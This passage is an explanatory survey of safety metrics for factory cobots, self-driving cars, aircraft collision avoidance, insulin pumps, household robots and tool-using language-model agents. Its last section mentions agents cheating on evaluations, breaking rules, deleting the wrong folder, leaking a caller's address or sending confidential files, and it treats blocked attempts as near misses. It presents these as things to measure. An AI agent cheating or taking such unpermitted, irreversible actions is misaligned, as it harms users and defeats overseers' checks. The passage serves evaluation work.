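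A change in the work can lower a score even if the robot stays the same. In another of their examples, a robot succeeds at four kinds of task in 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of attempts. When the hardest kind grows from 5% to 20% of the work, mostly in place of the easiest, overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.3%. An operator should therefore record the mix of tasks alongside the success rate.

### Robots beside people in factories

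Many factory robots slow down as a person approaches and stop if the gap falls below the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, defines this as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace (quoted in COVR's test protocol, *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*). ISO (2025) has since moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations, where a binding annex covers the separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the move made previously supplementary methods mandatory.

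For a robot that brakes at a steady rate a, Yang, Liu and colleagues write the distance as

S = v_h (T_r + v_r/a) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, and T_r is the robot's reaction time. C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in both positions.

Their example has a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. At first the robot reacts in 0.20 s and brakes at 2.0 m/s². Later its reaction time rises to 0.26 s, its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and its sensors become less certain:

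| Part of the distance | As designed | After deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.12 m | 1.75 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| Allowances C and Z | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| Required separation | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |

At a measured gap of 2.0 m, the margin is +0.10 m by the original calculation but −0.86 m in the robot's present condition. A monitoring system that keeps the original limit would miss the violation. Weaker braking alone adds 0.70 m to the required gap, so a maintenance team can also use the breakdown by cause to decide what to inspect first.

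The assumed walking speed matters as much as the robot's condition. DGUV, the umbrella body of German accident insurers, uses 1.6 m/s, as specified in a related standard. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s in a small workspace and scores a robot arm by the total time it spends closer to a person than the required distance. If the arm brakes steadily, that distance is about 0.35 m by the paper's figures but would be about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s, so the same recording could have much more time in violation.

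Cycle time, the time a robot takes to complete one round of its task, should be measured along with the margin because a robot that keeps stopping is safe but unproductive. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated 15,000 s of work near a moving person. A controller with the usual speed limit completed 41 rounds, about one every six minutes. A new controller that could also swerve completed 994, about one every 15 s. But it strayed far from its planned path, and in a real factory it might have hit a fixture. A second new controller, which limits how far the robot can swerve, had a 63% smaller mean path error. An evaluator who measured only cycle time and distance from people could have chosen the controller that strayed.

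Cycle time also depends on the size of the field, the area in which a person's presence stops the robot. With the design values above, the formula gives a maximum robot speed of 1.0 m/s for a 1.90 m field and 0.72 m/s for a 1.50 m field. Motion that takes 20 s at the higher speed would take 27.8 s at the lower one, so the smaller field saves time only if it avoids more than 7.8 s of stops per cycle.

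*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) applies this trade-off in two working factories. Cameras recorded where people walked over several shifts. A program replayed those paths against each permitted field size, counted the stops and selected the size with the least lost time. For one robot, the proposed field was 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites, though this is a small sample. The smaller field still met the separation requirement and a safety engineer had to approve it, so an error in the recordings would reduce output but not safety.

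An average cycle time does not show how unpredictable safety stops are. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of variation in cycle time, so an evaluator should report a high quantile as well as the mean.

For a release decision, the margin is the main measure, and cycle time helps compare designs that pass. Neither measures how hard the robot would hit someone. ISO 10218-2 also allows robots that may touch people, with force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The delivery robot falls outside the standard, which covers workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are working adults.

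### Automated driving

A self-driving fleet eventually covers enough distance for an evaluator to count real crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The last two columns below are calculated from the published differences and percentages:

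| Outcome | Fewer crashes | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Any airbag deployment | 357 | 82% | about 435 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% | about 58 | about 3 |

The bottom row is based on about three crashes, so even if the human figure were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

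The result also depends on the threshold for counting a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles, in which the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. Anyone who claims that a car is "80% safer" therefore needs to specify which outcome they measured.

A fleet-wide crash rate can hide a high rate in one city. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), police-reportable crashes per mile were 68% lower than for human drivers overall, but higher in Austin. In Waymo's own data, Austin accounts for 21 million of the 271 million miles, so even a poor record there would have little effect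 on the overall rate. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures don't show how they would perform elsewhere.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. The mix can help with debugging, since an unusually large share of one type suggests a specific weakness. But it would stay the same if a company halved its crashes of every type.

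Crash rates work well for monitoring a fleet and comparing it with human drivers, but they come too late for most release decisions. In Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash per 4.7 million miles. A new software version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than the human rate. Developers therefore have to compare versions in simulation first, using conflict measures such as time to collision. A version with fewer simulated conflicts may still crash more on the road if the simulator omits the cause of those crashes.

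### Aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Collisions are so rare that safety studies count near mid-air collisions instead. These studies usually define one as two aircraft passing within 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 m) vertically at the same moment. The main measure is the risk ratio:

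risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it

The risk ratio for a collision avoidance system is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it, counted over the same simulated encounters. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 10 do with it, so the ratio is 0.05. If six of those 10 also happened without the system, then the system prevented 194 and caused four. A different system could have the same ratio but cause none and fail to prevent 10. An evaluator should report the near mid-air collisions a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent, because a pilot endangered by following the system's instruction would have been safer without the system.

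The alert rate is a useful supporting measure, since a system could lower the risk ratio by issuing instructions in nearly every encounter. *Policy Validation* compares an optimised policy with one that follows simple thresholds for height and time. The optimised policy had far fewer collisions with about the same frequency of alerts, so it is clearly better on these two measures. The optimisation used a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change of instruction, so 100 changes counted as much as one collision.

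Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when there are few failures. For the optimised policy's three collisions in 10,000 encounters, the chapter's 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 10,000, although a negative rate is impossible. An exact interval would run from 0.6 to 8.8. In a harder test that started 20 s before the aircraft crossed, importance sampling produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from ordinary sampling, and reached an accurate estimate sooner.

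Risk ratios can support a release decision only if the simulated encounters and aircraft are realistic. The policy in the chapter was optimised for an aircraft that can change its vertical speed by 1 m/s every second. In the chapter's test with a limit of 0.25 m/s every second, the policy performs badly from some starting positions because the aircraft takes longer to follow the instruction. Certification tests should therefore repeat the comparison over a range of aircraft limits and pilot response times.

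### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the dose from a pump. It has no final state to reach, so success rate and time to goal don't apply. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within hours, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Both kinds of harm grow with duration, so time in violation is a good measure.

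An international panel of diabetes specialists published the usual targets in 2019. For most adults with type 1 diabetes, they are:

| Glucose level | Target share of time | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (in range) | more than 70% | more than 16.8 hours |
| Below 70 mg/dL | less than 4% | less than 58 minutes |
| Below 54 mg/dL | less than 1% | less than 14 minutes |
| Above 180 mg/dL | less than 25% | less than 6 hours |
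| Above 250 mg/dL | less than 5% | less than 72 minutes |

The two lower thresholds account for how low glucose falls by setting a tighter limit on time at the more dangerous level. Time in range can't replace them because it doesn't distinguish low glucose from high. Suppose two systems each keep a person in range for 75% of the day. One leaves them low for 2% and high for 23%, while the other leaves them low for 8% and high for 17%. The second breaks the limit on low glucose.

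Percentages also don't show how the low periods are distributed over time. The panel recommends judging a person's record over 14 days, and 1% of 14 days is 3.4 hours. A system could therefore stay within the 1% limit and still leave someone below 54 mg/dL for more than three hours in a single night. Reports should give the length of the longest low episode as well as the total.

The sensor adds error because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the lag is 10 minutes, the sensor shows 74 when the blood is already at 54. The panel asks for at least 70% of possible readings, which still allows gaps totaling more than four days in 14. If the gaps fall mostly during exercise, when glucose often drops, the measured time below range will be too short.

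Time in range suits comparisons between systems, and the same glucose sensor can provide it for daily monitoring. A release decision also needs counts of rare emergencies, including severe low blood glucose that requires another person's help and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that can occur when a pump stops delivering insulin. The sensor doesn't measure that acid, so a good glucose record can't rule out ketoacidosis.

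### Household manipulation

A household robot can break things permanently, so a developer comparing policies should start with the share of runs that complete the task without damage. The developer also has to state how much damage makes a run unsafe and report damage in failed runs separately.

Debugging requires more detail. Yang, Eppner and colleagues sort failures into missed grasps, dropped objects, invalid actions, unreachable targets and reasoning errors. They also measure the length and smoothness of the robot's path. Their list has no measure of damage, so a dropped sponge and a dropped glass count the same. Recording the object and its condition along with the failure type would distinguish them.

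Simulated damage is hard to trust because it depends on contact forces. Real materials deform under pressure and friction changes with speed, but simulators use simpler models to save computation (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). A small error in the simulated force can change whether a knock breaks a plate.

The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's average reward in simulation and in reality. That gap can be zero even if the robot breaks things more often in reality. Suppose the reward is the success rate minus half the breakage rate. A robot that succeeds in 80% of simulated runs and breaks something in 10% scores 0.75. If it succeeds in 85% of real runs and breaks something in 20%, it also scores 0.75. An evaluator should therefore calculate separate gaps for success and breakage.

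Physical tests are necessary before release, but a short series is weak evidence of safety. If a robot completes 59 runs without damage, we can be 95% confident only that it breaks something in fewer than one run in 20. Someone who used it several times a day could still lose an object every week.

### Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out tasks, such as issuing refunds, booking flights or deleting files, by calling other software, known as tools. It must follow rules such as "ask the customer before charging a card". The main measure is completion without a violation, which counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule at any step. ST-WebAgentBench, a 2024 set of tests for web-browsing agents, calls this completion under policy. METR likewise counts cheating runs as failures.

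An evaluator has to check what an agent said and which tools it called, as well as the outcome. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the expected one. This comparison would miss an agent telling a caller someone else's address, because that leaves the database unchanged.

No one has agreed on a distance to failure for such agents. The commands to delete the folders "reports/old" and "reports" differ by four characters, but the second may destroy years of work. Two substitutes capture part of what a margin would show:

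- The share of repeated runs in which the agent breaks a rule shows how likely a violation is, much like the elicitation probability for a single harmful answer. It doesn't show how bad the violation would be.
- Blocked attempts are the nearest thing to near misses. If the agent tries to delete the wrong folder and a permission check stops it, nothing is lost, but the same attempt could succeed on a system without that check.

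Repeating each task also distinguishes random mistakes from consistent ones. Suppose agent X completes each of ten tasks within the rules 90% of the time, while agent Y always does so on nine tasks and never on the tenth. Both average 90%, but τ-bench also reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. For eight attempts, this chance averages 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% for X and 90% for Y. Y is easier to make safe, because a developer can block the tenth task until Y can do it.

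Completion without a violation works well for comparing agents, the log of tool calls is useful for debugging, and blocked attempts are useful for monitoring. When deciding whether to release an agent, an evaluator should set separate limits for irreversible actions, such as sending money. An agent that drafts a hundred bad emails for review has done less harm than one that sends a single confidential file. All these measures depend on someone having written the relevant rule, so they can miss harm that the rules don't cover.

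### Measures by application

| Application | Main measure | Supporting measure | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots beside people in factories | Margin to the protective separation distance | Cycle time, including a high quantile | Force of any contact, and worn brakes if the limit stays fixed |
| Automated driving | Crashes per mile at a stated severity | Conflicts in simulation | New software versions, and poor results in one city |
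| Aircraft collision avoidance | Risk ratio for near mid-air collisions | Alert rate, and near collisions that the system causes | Unrealistic encounters or aircraft responses |
| Automated insulin delivery | Time in range and time below range | Longest low episode and count of emergencies | Sensor lag, missing readings and ketoacidosis |
| Household manipulation | Share of runs completed without damage | Damage in failed runs, by type of failure | Errors in simulated contact forces |
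| Tool-using language-model agents | Completion without a rule violation | Blocked attempts and consistency over repeated runs | Harm that no rule covers, and how close a safe run came to failure |
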